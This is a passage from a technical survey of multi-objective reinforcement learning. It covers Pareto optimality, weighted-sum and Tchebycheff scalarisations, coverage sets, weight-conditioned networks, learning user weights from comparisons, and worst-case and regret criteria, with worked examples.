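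3. None of the $a_i$ is negative. If one were, increasing that entry of $x$ far enough would bring the sum below $b$ without leaving $U$.
4. The vector $v$ is attainable, and vectors in $U$ come arbitrarily close to it, so its own sum is exactly $b$. No attainable vector has a higher sum.

Dividing the $a_i$ by their total turns them into weights.

Some of these weights could still be zero. If the attainable set were a round disc, its rightmost point would be Pareto-optimal, but it would maximise a weighted sum only if all the weight were on reward 1. In a finite decision process, no Pareto-optimal policy requires a zero weight, because the attainable set is a polytope, with flat faces and sharp corners. Mifrani and Noll (2025) prove in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly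 when it maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Qiu and colleagues reach the same result by examining the faces of the polytope.

Linear programming also shows why the weights can be positive. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, a linear programme can find the most total return an agent could add to $v$ without lowering the return on any reward. If $v$ belongs to a Pareto-optimal policy, this maximum is zero. The duality theorem of linear programming then gives each reward a weight of at least 1, such that no attainable vector has a larger weighted sum than $v$. Dividing these weights by their total makes them sum to 1 and keeps them strictly positive. The same programme is a practical test for any policy. If the maximum is above zero, the solution describes a policy that dominates the one being tested.

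### Hidden weights

If randomising is allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weighted sum of the rewards. An agent that aims only for Pareto optimality therefore still acts on weights, even if nobody chose them. For example, when c is 7, an agent that takes A acts as if reward 1 had a weight of at least 0.7.

The implied weights also have to agree from one decision to the next. Consider an agent that chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 1) in one task and between (1, 0) and (0, 4) in another. Every option is Pareto-optimal within its own task. If the agent takes (0, 1) and then (1, 0), however, it earns (1, 1) in total, when it could have had (4, 4). Its first choice makes sense only if reward 1 has a weight of 0.2 or less, and its second only if that weight is at least 0.8. Checking each decision separately for Pareto optimality would miss the mistake. (The case is different for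 principals who disagree about how the environment works, since their best joint policy may shift its priorities as evidence comes in.)

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each Pareto-optimal policy, but other policies may be optimal under the same weights. When c is 4 and the agent may randomise, the Pareto-optimal policies are A, B and every lottery between them. All of these tie at equal weights, and at any other weights only A or only B is optimal. Two owners who wanted a fair coin toss between A and B could not get it by adjusting the weights. Even at equal weights, a standard planner would usually return A or B.

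Li and colleagues show that, in general, the corners of the attainable set correspond to deterministic policies. A weighted sum always has a maximiser at a corner, and points between corners can at best tie with it. Qiu and colleagues conclude that weighted sums give a designer poor control over which Pareto-optimal policy the agent will follow.

### Compromises that no weights select

If the agent cannot randomise, some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum of the rewards. When c is 4, neither A nor B dominates C, so C is Pareto-optimal among the three actions, but no weights make it the best choice.

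In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company can send its equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different needs. If the amounts there are too small, no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable site. Choosing it then implies a nonlinear scalarisation, even if the owner could not write it down.

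An agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards may never choose a Pareto-optimal policy, even one that scores only slightly below the maximum. Qiu and colleagues construct a choice that includes actions worth (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3), all of them Pareto-optimal. The action worth (0.65, 0.3) comes closest to the best weighted sum at equal weights, where it scores 0.475 against 0.5, a gap of 5 per cent. The agent will therefore never take this action, whatever the weights.

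Weighted sums can reach compromises more easily when there are more rewards. Suppose there are $k$ rewards, each with its own action that earns 10 for that reward and nothing for the rest. The best of these actions has a weighted sum of at least $10/k$, and exactly $10/k$ when the weights are equal. A compromise that earns $c$ under every reward is therefore optimal for some weights if and only if $c$ is at least $10/k$. This threshold is 5 with two rewards and 1 with ten.

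If lotteries are allowed, the theorem implies that some other policy dominates any policy that no choice of weights makes optimal. A fair toss between A and B dominates C when c is 4. In the example from Qiu and colleagues, taking the first action 35 per cent of the time and the second otherwise earns (0.675, 0.325), which dominates (0.65, 0.3).

In a long task, the agent can alternate between actions instead of tossing a coin to choose one. In White's problem, the three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step, and alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.4, alternating earns about (3.57, 1.43) and always taking the third action earns about (1.67, 1.67), so neither dominates. Compromises that no weighted sum can reach therefore matter most when an agent chooses only once or when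 later rewards are heavily discounted.

### Average returns and actual outcomes

A fair toss between A and B earns (5, 5) only on average, and on any one toss one of the rewards is zero. Someone who cares about the result of a single toss may reasonably prefer C, even when it is worth only (4, 4).

To make this precise, let $G$ be the vector of total rewards in a single run, so that the return vector is its expectation, $\mathbb{E}[G]$. Let $u$ be a utility function, a scalarisation that expresses how much someone values a given vector. There are two ways to score a policy:

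$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

The left expression is the utility of the expected returns, and the right one is the expected utility of the returns. They are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum but can differ greatly otherwise. The table compares C with the coin toss when c is 4.

| Utility function | C | Coin toss, utility of expected returns | Coin toss, expected utility |
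|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two returns | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of their square roots | 4 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Lower of the two returns | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Under the utility of expected returns, the coin toss always beats C. Under expected utility, C wins with both nonlinear functions.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a similar example with a robot taxi. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots left before it has to recharge. A ride takes one slot, and so does driving to neighbourhood B. The taxi can provide either three rides in A, one ride in each neighbourhood, or two rides in B, for totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). No weights make (1, 1) optimal, because with weights that sum to 1 its weighted sum is 1, while the better of the other two plans always has a weighted sum of at least 1.2.

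If the taxi stays in A with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes straight to B, it earns (1.2, 1.2) on average, which dominates the (1, 1) it earns by giving one ride in each neighbourhood. But on each shift, one of the two neighbourhoods gets no rides. Peng and colleagues measure fairness by the geometric mean of the two totals. This random choice scores 1.2 if the mean is applied to the average totals, and 0 if it is applied to each shift. The plan with one ride in each neighbourhood scores 1 both ways.

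The right choice depends on whether the user benefits from average results over many runs or from the result of a single run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average speed and power use, so the utility of expected returns makes sense. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about their own result, so expected utility is appropriate.

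For two owners who share a machine, the answer also depends on what the returns measure. If they measure hours of use, an owner may prefer a guaranteed 4 hours to an even chance of 10 or none. If the returns are utilities that already include each owner's attitude to risk, both owners prefer the coin toss, and an agent that chose C would make the outcome more equal against both owners' wishes. Taking turns, as in White's problem, often avoids the dilemma because both owners then get something on every run, rather than only on average.

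Mertens and colleagues also consider applying the utility function at each step and then adding up the results. This suits harms that happen in an instant. A car that hits something hard may injure its passengers, but many light bumps do not equal one severe crash. They argue that a single problem may need several of these timescales, and illustrate this with three workers who share three jobs involving toxic substances. Less skilled workers absorb more of the toxin.

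Leaving out random variation, the most skilled worker receives a dose of 17.5 per day on the most toxic job, or 525 over a 30-day month. The monthly risk in their model rises fastest at around 400. If the second worker swapped jobs with the first for eight days, the highest monthly total would fall to 444, but the second worker's dose on those days would be 28, above the 25 at which daily risk rises fastest. A schedule that is good for the month can therefore be bad for particular days. Mertens and colleagues report that the criteria led to different policies in their example, and that considering all the timescales together led to yet another.

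### Tchebycheff scalarisation

A designer who wants the compromise that weighted sums miss can measure distance from an ideal point instead. The ideal point lists the highest return achievable under each reward, $J_1^*, \dots, J_k^*$, and usually no single policy can reach it. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which takes its name from the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, multiplies each reward's shortfall from the ideal by a weight and keeps only the largest result:

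$$T_w(\pi) = \max_i \; w_i\big(J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. In the running example, the ideal point is (10, 10). When c is 4 and the weights are equal, A and B each score 5 because each falls short by 10 on one reward. C falls short by 6 on both rewards and scores 3, so the agent chooses it. Without randomisation, C is the best choice for any weight on reward 1 between 0.375 and 0.625.

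The method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whatever the shape of the attainable set. Take a Pareto-optimal policy $\pi$ and set each weight in proportion to $1/(J_i^* - J_i(\pi))$. All its weighted shortfalls are then equal. A policy with a lower score would have a smaller shortfall on every reward, so it would dominate $\pi$, which is impossible. A policy with the same score must do at least as well as $\pi$ on every reward, and since it cannot dominate $\pi$, it must have exactly the same returns. These weights therefore single out $\pi$'s return vector, which a weighted sum may fail to do. (If $\pi$ already achieves the ideal for some reward, the formula divides by zero, so Qiu and colleagues move the ideal point slightly further away.)

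This also gives the owners better control over lotteries. When c is 4 and the agent may randomise, the best policy takes A with a probability equal to the weight on reward 1. Raising that weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of A from 49 to 51 per cent, whereas the weighted sum would switch completely from B to A.

With other weights, policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal may tie for the lowest score. For example, if the ideal is (10, 10), policies that earn (5, 5) and (5, 8) both have a largest shortfall of 5, although the second dominates the first. Roijers and colleagues break such ties by adding a very small multiple of the total weighted shortfall to the score, which favours (5, 8) here. Smoothed versions, which replace the maximum with a differentiable approximation, can also separate Pareto-optimal policies from only weakly optimal ones.

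Tchebycheff scalarisation still depends on the units of each reward, because doubling a reward also doubles its shortfall. It also doesn't always choose C. If the agent may randomise and the score applies to expected returns, a fair toss scores 2.5 when c is 4, which beats C's 3 because lower is better. To get C, the designer has to either forbid randomising or apply the score to each actual outcome, which raises the toss's score to 5.

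### Why nonlinear scores no longer add up over time

Nonlinear scores are harder to plan with because, unlike weighted sums, they generally can't be computed by scoring each step separately and adding up the results. Roijers and colleagues show this with a task of two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). They use equal weights, an ideal point of (3, 3), no discounting and a small multiple of 0.01, and they reverse the sign so that higher scores are better. The total is (3, 3), which matches the ideal and scores 0. Scored separately, each step has a weighted shortfall of 1.5 plus 0.015 for the extra term, so it scores −1.515. An agent that added up the step scores would therefore give the ideal result −3.03 instead of 0.

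Standard planning methods rely on this addition. They work backwards from the end of the task and calculate the best action in each state from the rewards still to come, which is possible because past rewards do not affect the choice. Peng and colleagues show that past rewards do affect it when the agent maximises the product of two totals. Suppose the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). On its own, (1, 1) has the higher product. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), then choosing (1, 1) brings the totals to (1, 11), with a product of 11, while (10, 0) brings them to (10, 10), with a product of 100. The best action therefore depends on what the agent has already earned, even when the state of the environment is the same.

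Some methods avoid this problem when the utility is applied to expected returns. Roijers and colleagues describe a method by Perny and Weng that finds the best Tchebycheff score by linear programming. It computes the smallest number $z$ such that some occupancy measure keeps every weighted shortfall at or below $z$. The solution is often a stochastic policy. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm instead alternates between improving the policy for a weighted sum and moving weight towards the rewards with the largest shortfalls. It also needs stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient method for deterministic ones as an open question.

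To maximize expected utility, the agent has to keep track of its accumulated rewards. Peng and colleagues do this by adding the running totals and the number of remaining steps to the state, and rounding the totals to a grid to limit how many values they can take. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if the utility function is smooth and the grid is fine enough. But the grid grows very quickly with the number of rewards. With 100 levels for each reward, it has 10,000 cells for two rewards and 10 billion for five, and the agent needs a separate plan for each cell in every state and at every step.

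## When the weights are revealed later: sets of policies and policies that take weights as input

An agent that has to plan before it learns its weights can prepare a coverage set and choose a policy from it once the weights are known. This takes more computation than solving the problem for a single weighting, but the agent does the work only once, in advance.

### Plan now, choose later

Roijers and colleagues divide multi-objective decision-making into planning, selection and execution. In their unknown weights scenario, the weights become known between planning and selection, as when a transport authority waits for the day's price of pollution credits. In the decision support scenario, nobody states the weights, and a person or committee chooses informally from the set of policies found in planning. The known weights scenario has no selection phase because one policy is enough, although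 a nonlinear scalarisation can still make that policy hard to find.

What the set has to contain depends on how the user will choose. If the user will apply a weighted sum, a convex coverage set is enough. It contains, for every weighting, a policy with the highest weighted sum. A user who might apply some other scalarisation that increases with every reward needs a Pareto coverage set. For every allowed policy, this contains one that dominates it or has the same return vector. The smallest such sets for the running example, without lotteries, are:

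| | c = 7 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex coverage set | A, B and C | A and B |
| Pareto coverage set | A, B and C | A, B and C |

If c is 7 and the weight on reward 1 turns out to be 0.4, the agent picks C from the set without further planning.

A coverage set can leave out policies that are optimal for some weights. If c were 5, C would be optimal at equal weights, but A and B would be just as good there, so the set could omit C. When the agent may randomise, the set can omit many more policies, because choosing at random among the policies in a finite convex coverage set can produce every return vector on the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues therefore recommend the convex set even for nonlinear scalarisations, provided that the agent may randomise and the user judges policies by their average returns.

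### Computing every policy that is best for some weights

In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) give an algorithm that finds a convex coverage set in a single run. In their example, a guinea pig in a maze can eat only one of four stashes of food.

| Location | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

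Chester likes only hay and should go to location 1. Milo likes only carrot and should go to location 2. Louis likes both equally and should go to location 3. In general, location 1 is best when the weight on hay is above 0.6, location 2 when it is below 0.4, and location 3 in between. No guinea pig should ever go to location 4. It comes closest at a weight of 0.6, where it is worth 0.58 and locations 1 and 3 are both worth 0.6. (Location 4 is Pareto-optimal among the four, but a guinea pig that went to location 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise to location 3 would average 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot.)

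The algorithm extends value iteration, a standard method for problems with one reward. Value iteration stores a number for each pair of state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. It repeatedly updates each number from the best numbers in the states that might come next. Barrett and Narayanan store a set of return vectors instead of a number. Their update for a state $s$ and action $a$ works as follows:

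1. For each possible next state, pool the sets of vectors for all the actions available there.
2. Delete every vector that is not best for any weights.
3. Combine the sets for the different next states by taking one vector from each, averaging them according to the probabilities of those states, and again deleting the vectors that are never best.
4. Multiply the remaining vectors by the discount factor and add the reward vector for taking $a$ in $s$.

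The program repeats these updates until the sets settle. In symbols,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathrm{hull}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is now a set of vectors, $r(s,a)$ is the reward vector, and "hull" stands for the deletion in step 2.

For example, suppose the maze first forks left towards locations 1 and 2 or right towards locations 3 and 4. At the right-hand fork, location 4 is better than location 3 only when the weight on hay is above two thirds, so the program keeps both vectors. At the first fork, it compares all four vectors and deletes location 4's, because location 1 is better at those weights. The program can safely delete a vector as soon as it is never best in some state, because any plan that passes through that state would do at least as well with another vector.

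The proof of correctness uses the same idea. For any fixed weights, each update changes the highest weighted sum in each set exactly as ordinary value iteration would, so these sums converge to the optimal values for those weights. Since this holds for all weights, a single run solves every weighted problem.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of vectors in each set, $n$, and the number of rewards, $d$. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that each update takes up to about $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ times as much computation as with a single reward. With 10 vectors and 5 rewards, that is a factor of 10,000. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is best for some weights.

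Actual sets can be much smaller. In one test, an agent collects two resources on a grid and brings them back to base. Two squares hold enemies, each with a 10 per cent chance of attacking and sending the agent home empty-handed. With separate rewards for the two resources and for avoiding attacks, six policies cover all non-negative weights. One goes straight to the second resource and avoids both enemies, while another collects both resources and walks through both enemy squares. Knowing something about the weights in advance also reduces the computation, because the program can delete vectors that are best only for weights that cannot occur. If the set is still too large, a designer can keep a few policies chosen to limit regret.

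### One network for all weights

When there are too many states to store a set of vectors for each one, as with images from a video game, a program can instead train a neural network that takes the weights as an extra input. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train a network that takes a state and the weights and predicts a return vector for each action. The agent then takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum under those weights.

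Earlier networks of this kind learned about each weighting only from their own predictions for that weighting. Yang and colleagues also use predictions for other weightings. To update the prediction for weights $w$ after a step that leads to state $s'$, their program searches over both the next action $a'$ and alternative weights $w'$ for the vector with the highest value of

$$w \cdot Q(s', a', w').$$

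The program adds the discounted winner to the reward vector it has just received, and trains the network towards the total. Suppose a step leads to the choice in the running example with c = 7, and the network has learned C's vector, (7, 7), only for equal weights. When the program trains on a weight of 0.4, it can use that vector without rediscovering C. Yang and colleagues call this the envelope method, and prove that its exact version converges to the best weighted sum for all weights. In practice, they search over a random sample of weights.

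The network is hard to train because the best return vector changes suddenly at some weights. Training therefore starts with predicting the return vectors, then gradually shifts to matching their weighted sums.

One test used a tree with 64 fruits that contained different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit was best for some weights. The envelope method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the best fruits, compared with 0.914 for the older kind of update. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five rewards, the envelope method roughly doubled the average weighted score, from 163 to 321, though both scores varied widely across the five runs.

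### Why weighted sums jump

The envelope method relies on weighted sums, so even with a perfectly trained network, a user would mostly get returns at the corners of the attainable set. When c is 7, the agent switches abruptly from C to A as the user raises the weight on reward 1 past 0.7. At exactly 0.7, every lottery between C and A has the same weighted sum as C and A themselves, so the weights do not determine a single return vector.

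In May 2026, Kubo and colleagues proposed a method that avoids both the jumps and the ties. They replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For $k$ rewards, the score is

$$u_w(J) = -\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - J_i)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the policy's return vector, and $I_i$ is at least as high as any achievable return under reward $i$. When the smoothing parameter $\tau$ is close to zero, the largest weighted shortfall determines almost the whole score, and increasing $\tau$ gives the other shortfalls more influence.

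The table compares the two scores when c is 7, the agent may randomise, the ideal point is (10, 10) and $\tau$ is 1.

| Weight on reward 1 | Return vector, weighted sum | Return vector, smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| 0.6 | (7, 7) | (7.1, 6.8) |
| 0.69 | (7, 7) | (7.8, 5.2) |
| 0.71 | (10, 0) | (7.9, 4.8) |
| 0.8 | (10, 0) | (8.8, 2.7) |
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

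Between 0.69 and 0.71 the weighted sum takes everything away from reward 2, while the smooth score takes away only 0.4.

Kubo and colleagues prove three things about the smooth score in finite problems where the agent may randomise:

- Each choice of strictly positive weights gives exactly one best return vector, and that vector is Pareto-optimal.
- Every Pareto-optimal return vector is the best one for some strictly positive weights.
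- If no weight falls below some fixed positive level, the best vector changes continuously with the weights, and a small change in the weights moves it by at most a constant multiple of that change.

The best vector is unique because maximising $u_w$ is equivalent to minimising the sum of exponentials, which curves upwards in every direction. If two different vectors both had the lowest sum, the point halfway between them would have a lower one, and that point is attainable because the attainable set is convex. The best vector is also Pareto-optimal, because the score rises whenever any return rises and the others stay the same. Several policies may still earn this vector.

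The changes are continuous but can still be steep. The constant in the proof depends on $\tau$, the ideal point and the lowest permitted weight, and it can be very large. For the running example with $\tau = 1$, an ideal point of (11, 11) and no weight below 0.1, it is about 65 million, which is too large to be a useful limit when returns only run from 0 to 10. The actual changes in the table are far smaller.

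The weights also mean something different under the smooth score. If 0.8 is the probability that reward 1 is the true one, A earns 8 on average and the smooth method's choice earns 7.6. An agent that is uncertain about its reward and wants the highest average should therefore use the weighted sum. The smooth score suits a user who adjusts the weights to choose a trade-off and wants to be able to reach every compromise on the Pareto front.

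### How the smooth method finds its policy

Nonlinear scores do not add up over time, so standard planning cannot maximise $u_w$ directly. Kubo and colleagues solve a series of ordinary problems instead. Starting from some policy $\pi_0$ that gives every action a positive probability, each round does the following:

1. Compute the return vector $J$ of the current policy $\pi_k$.
2. Calculate how much the score would rise with each return. This gives temporary weights

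$$g_i = w_i\,\frac{\exp\big(w_i(I_i-J_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_j(I_j-J_j)/\tau\big)},$$

   which are highest for rewards with large weighted shortfalls.

3. Add up the rewards using the temporary weights, and compute values $Q_{k+1}(s,a)$ for this single reward, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$.
4. Update the policy by

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q_{k+1}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

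   where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the agent can choose only between A and B, the weights are equal, and it currently takes A 90 per cent of the time. It earns (9, 1), so reward 2 has a much larger shortfall and gets 98 per cent of the temporary weight. With $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the next policy takes A about 85 per cent of the time, and later rounds approach an even split. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of A falls to 7 per cent in one round, far past an even split. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the gap between the current score and the best one after $k$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$. After any fixed number of rounds, the policy is also continuous in the weights if the starting policy was.

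CAPQL, an older method, smooths its policies by adding a permanent bonus for randomness to the weighted sum. The bonus can pull the policy away from the Pareto front. Kubo and colleagues penalise only changes from the previous policy, so the penalty disappears as the policy settles. They compared the methods on a problem with four states, two rewards and 100 different weightings. Weighted sums found only the corners of the front. CAPQL either left gaps or missed the front, depending on the size of its bonus. The new method produced policies on the front and spread them more evenly.

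### Results on eight benchmark tasks

For larger problems, Kubo and colleagues train two neural networks that both take the weights as input, one to predict return vectors and the other to choose actions. They tested this version on eight tasks with between two and six rewards, using 2 million steps of experience and eight random seeds per task. They compared it with five other methods, including a simpler variant of their own.

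Hypervolume measures how much of the space of return vectors the results dominate, measured from a fixed, poor reference point. Expected utility is found by taking the best result's score for each of many weightings and averaging those scores. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring results. The table gives average ranks over the eight tasks, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
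|---|---|---|---|
| Full smooth method | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| Simpler smooth variant | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| C-MORL (a set of separate policies) | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |

The lead on hypervolume is clear, but the lead on expected utility is well within the margin of error, and a rank of 3.12 out of six is only slightly better than the midpoint of 3.5. Sparsity can be misleading because a method that finds only one result has no gaps between results. For example, on a task in which a cart mines two ores, the weighted sum had perfect sparsity but a hypervolume of zero.

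Results varied considerably by task, and a single network is not always a good substitute for a set of policies. The full method had the highest hypervolume on three of the eight tasks and never ranked below third. But on a simulated moon landing, it had the lowest expected utility of the six methods, and on the standard version of a treasure-hunting task, C-MORL's set of separate policies achieved almost twice its hypervolume.

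The proofs do not cover these networks, because they assume a finite problem with exact calculations, in which the agent might start in any state. The networks also have to estimate the ideal point, although multiplying the estimate by factors from 0.1 to 5 did not consistently make the results worse. For robots with continuous movements, Kubo and colleagues tested only the simpler variant, because the full update is difficult to run stably there.

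### Does a network with a weight input count as one policy?

A network that takes the weights as input is a single function, so a designer trains and stores only one network. It is also formally a single policy if we treat the weights as part of the state. In this enlarged problem, one policy can be optimal from every starting state, because states with different weights are distinct and can have different best actions.

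The rewards still conflict. When c is 4 and all weights are equally likely, an agent that is told the weight earns 7.5 on average, while no fixed choice averages more than 5. The extra reward comes only from knowing the weight. If the agent is told the weight is 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, it takes A and earns 1 instead of 9.

The network behaves optimally for each weighting it receives, but no single behavior is optimal for all of them, so someone still has to supply the weights.

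### Learning the weights from a user

The simplest evidence of someone's weights is what they do. Barrett and Narayanan suggest running their method in reverse, by observing someone's actions and keeping only the weights for which those actions are optimal. If a guinea pig knows the maze, chooses rationally and goes to location 3, it must put a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on hay.

An agent can also estimate the weights by trial and error. Yang and colleagues gave their trained agent a new task with a single reward and let it search for the weights that earned the most reward. After 15 episodes in the fruit tree task, it put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted, and 0.75 on vitamins when only vitamins counted. It was less accurate in Super Mario, where it had 100 episodes. When only defeating enemies counted, it put a weight of 0.23 on enemies and 0.39 on coins.

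Comparisons allow a more systematic approach. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent knows the environment and the reward functions, but not the user's fixed weights. The agent also has a "do nothing" policy that earns zero under every reward. It uses this policy to find out how much better one policy is than another, which it cannot learn by comparing them directly.

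In the running example, suppose the user's weight on reward 1 is 0.6, so A is worth 6 to them and B is worth 4. The agent asks whether they prefer B or a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If they prefer B, it raises $p$, and if they prefer the lottery, it lowers $p$. The user becomes indifferent at $p = 2/3$, which implies that

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10w = 10(1-w),$$

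and therefore $w = 0.6$. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten questions locate $p$ to within about a thousandth. With more rewards, the agent does the same for enough policies to solve for all the weights.

A real user cannot detect very small differences. Shao and colleagues assume that the user answers "indistinguishable" when two policies differ in value by $\varepsilon$ or less. No number of such comparisons can then pin down the exact weights. For $k$ rewards, they prove that on the order of $k \log(k/\varepsilon)$ questions are enough to find a policy whose value is within about

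$$k^{13/6}\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$$

of the best, up to a constant factor. The cube root makes this a weak guarantee. A user who could detect differences a thousand times smaller would improve it only tenfold. Whether a better method exists is an open question.

People may also find a policy hard to judge from a table of states and actions. Shao and colleagues show how to summarise any policy by at most $k+1$ example runs, each with a probability, whose average return vector exactly matches the policy's. For example, a traveller might compare a train to the airport that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise.

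Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, allow for inconsistent answers and ask their questions while the agent is still training. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It assumes that the user prefers run $i$ to run $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\,w\cdot R_i}}{e^{\,w\cdot R_i} + e^{\,w\cdot R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the vectors of total reward for the two runs. After each answer it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and trains the agent on the average weights, which is the right objective for an agent that expects to learn nothing more. From the runs it has sampled, it picks the pair whose comparison should rule out the most weights.

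In one test, an agent had to operate a fire extinguisher and lead six lost people out of a small grid. A simulated user favoured whichever run saved more people, with time at the extinguisher as a tie-breaker. The agent consistently saved everyone after 10 questions, and after 25 it also used the extinguisher well. These results are averages over three training runs. The simulated user never made a mistake, so a person would probably have to answer more questions.

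### What comparisons cannot recover

All these methods start with known or separately learned reward functions and look only for the weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask whether the reward functions can also be learned from comparisons. A user compares two runs and can say that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Many existing methods discard such undecided answers, but Drago and colleagues use them as evidence of a conflict.

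In this model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the differences between the two runs, summed over all the rewards. The chance that the user answers "incomparable" rises with the spread of those differences multiplied by the user's sensitivity to conflict. Suppose one run is better by 3 under reward 1 and worse by 1 under reward 2. The differences (3, −1) sum to 2, and each is 2 away from their average. Swapping the rewards gives (−1, 3), which has the same sum and spread, so one cannot tell from the user's answers which reward is which.

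The answers also do not determine the size of the conflict. If the program assumes the user is twice as sensitive to conflict as they really are, differences of (2, 0) fit the same answers. The program then cannot determine whether the run is worse under reward 2 or merely no better.

Drago and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards can be identified from exact answer probabilities if the comparisons are varied enough and the rewards are linear in known features. A policy that maximises the unweighted sum can therefore be learned safely from these answers. With two rewards, only the labels of the separate functions and the scale of their conflict remain uncertain. With three or more, infinitely many sets of reward functions give the same answers. For example, differences of (2, −1, −1) and about (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, but only the first includes a loss under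 reward 3.

With two rewards, any policy that is best for some strictly positive weighting of the learned rewards is Pareto-optimal for the true ones. But overestimating the user's sensitivity narrows the range of policies a program can offer. If the program's estimate is four times too high, learned weights from 0 to 1 correspond to true weights from 0.375 to 0.625. In the running example with c = 7, the program would then offer only C, even to users who wanted A or B.

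With three rewards, Pareto optimality is guaranteed only when the weights are fairly close to equal. When they are further from equal, another policy may be better under every reward, although Drago and colleagues bound how much better it can be. The region around equal weights where the guarantee holds shrinks as the number of rewards grows, from a radius of about 0.41 for three rewards to about 0.11 for ten.

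These limits apply to their model of how people answer, and other kinds of questions can reveal more. If a program asks which run is faster and, separately, which is safer, each answer concerns only one reward, so the two don't get mixed up. But someone first has to choose speed and safety as the rewards to ask about.

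## When the weights are never revealed: worst case and regret

An agent that never learns its weights can still limit how badly it does, whichever reward function counts.

A maximin policy has the highest worst return, so it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi).$$

A minimax-regret policy has the smallest worst regret. If $J_i^*$ is again the highest return that any policy earns under reward $i$, it solves

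$$\min_\pi \max_i \big(J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

This is Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and the ideal point $(J_1^*, \dots, J_k^*)$.

Both formulas use only the separate rewards, but their guarantees hold for every weighting. A fixed policy's weighted return is linear in the weights, so it is lowest when all the weight is on one reward. The policy's regret is the best achievable weighted return, $V(w)$, minus its own weighted return. This regret is convex in the weights, so it is highest when all the weight is on one reward. For example, a policy with regret of at most 3 under each reward has regret of at most 3 under any weighted average of them.

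The table gives the worst expected return and the worst regret in the running example.

| Policy | Worst return, c = 7 | Worst regret, c = 7 | Worst return, c = 4 | Worst regret, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fair toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When c is 7, the two returns of any lottery add up to at most 14. No policy can therefore have a worst return above 7, and C is best by both criteria. When c is 4, the returns add up to at most 10, and the fair toss is best by both criteria.

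The toss earns 5 only in expectation, and only if the reward that counts doesn't depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent could choose the reward after seeing the coin, the agent would get 0. Against such an opponent, or if the agent cannot randomise, C is the best choice even when c is 4.

### How the scale of the rewards changes the answer

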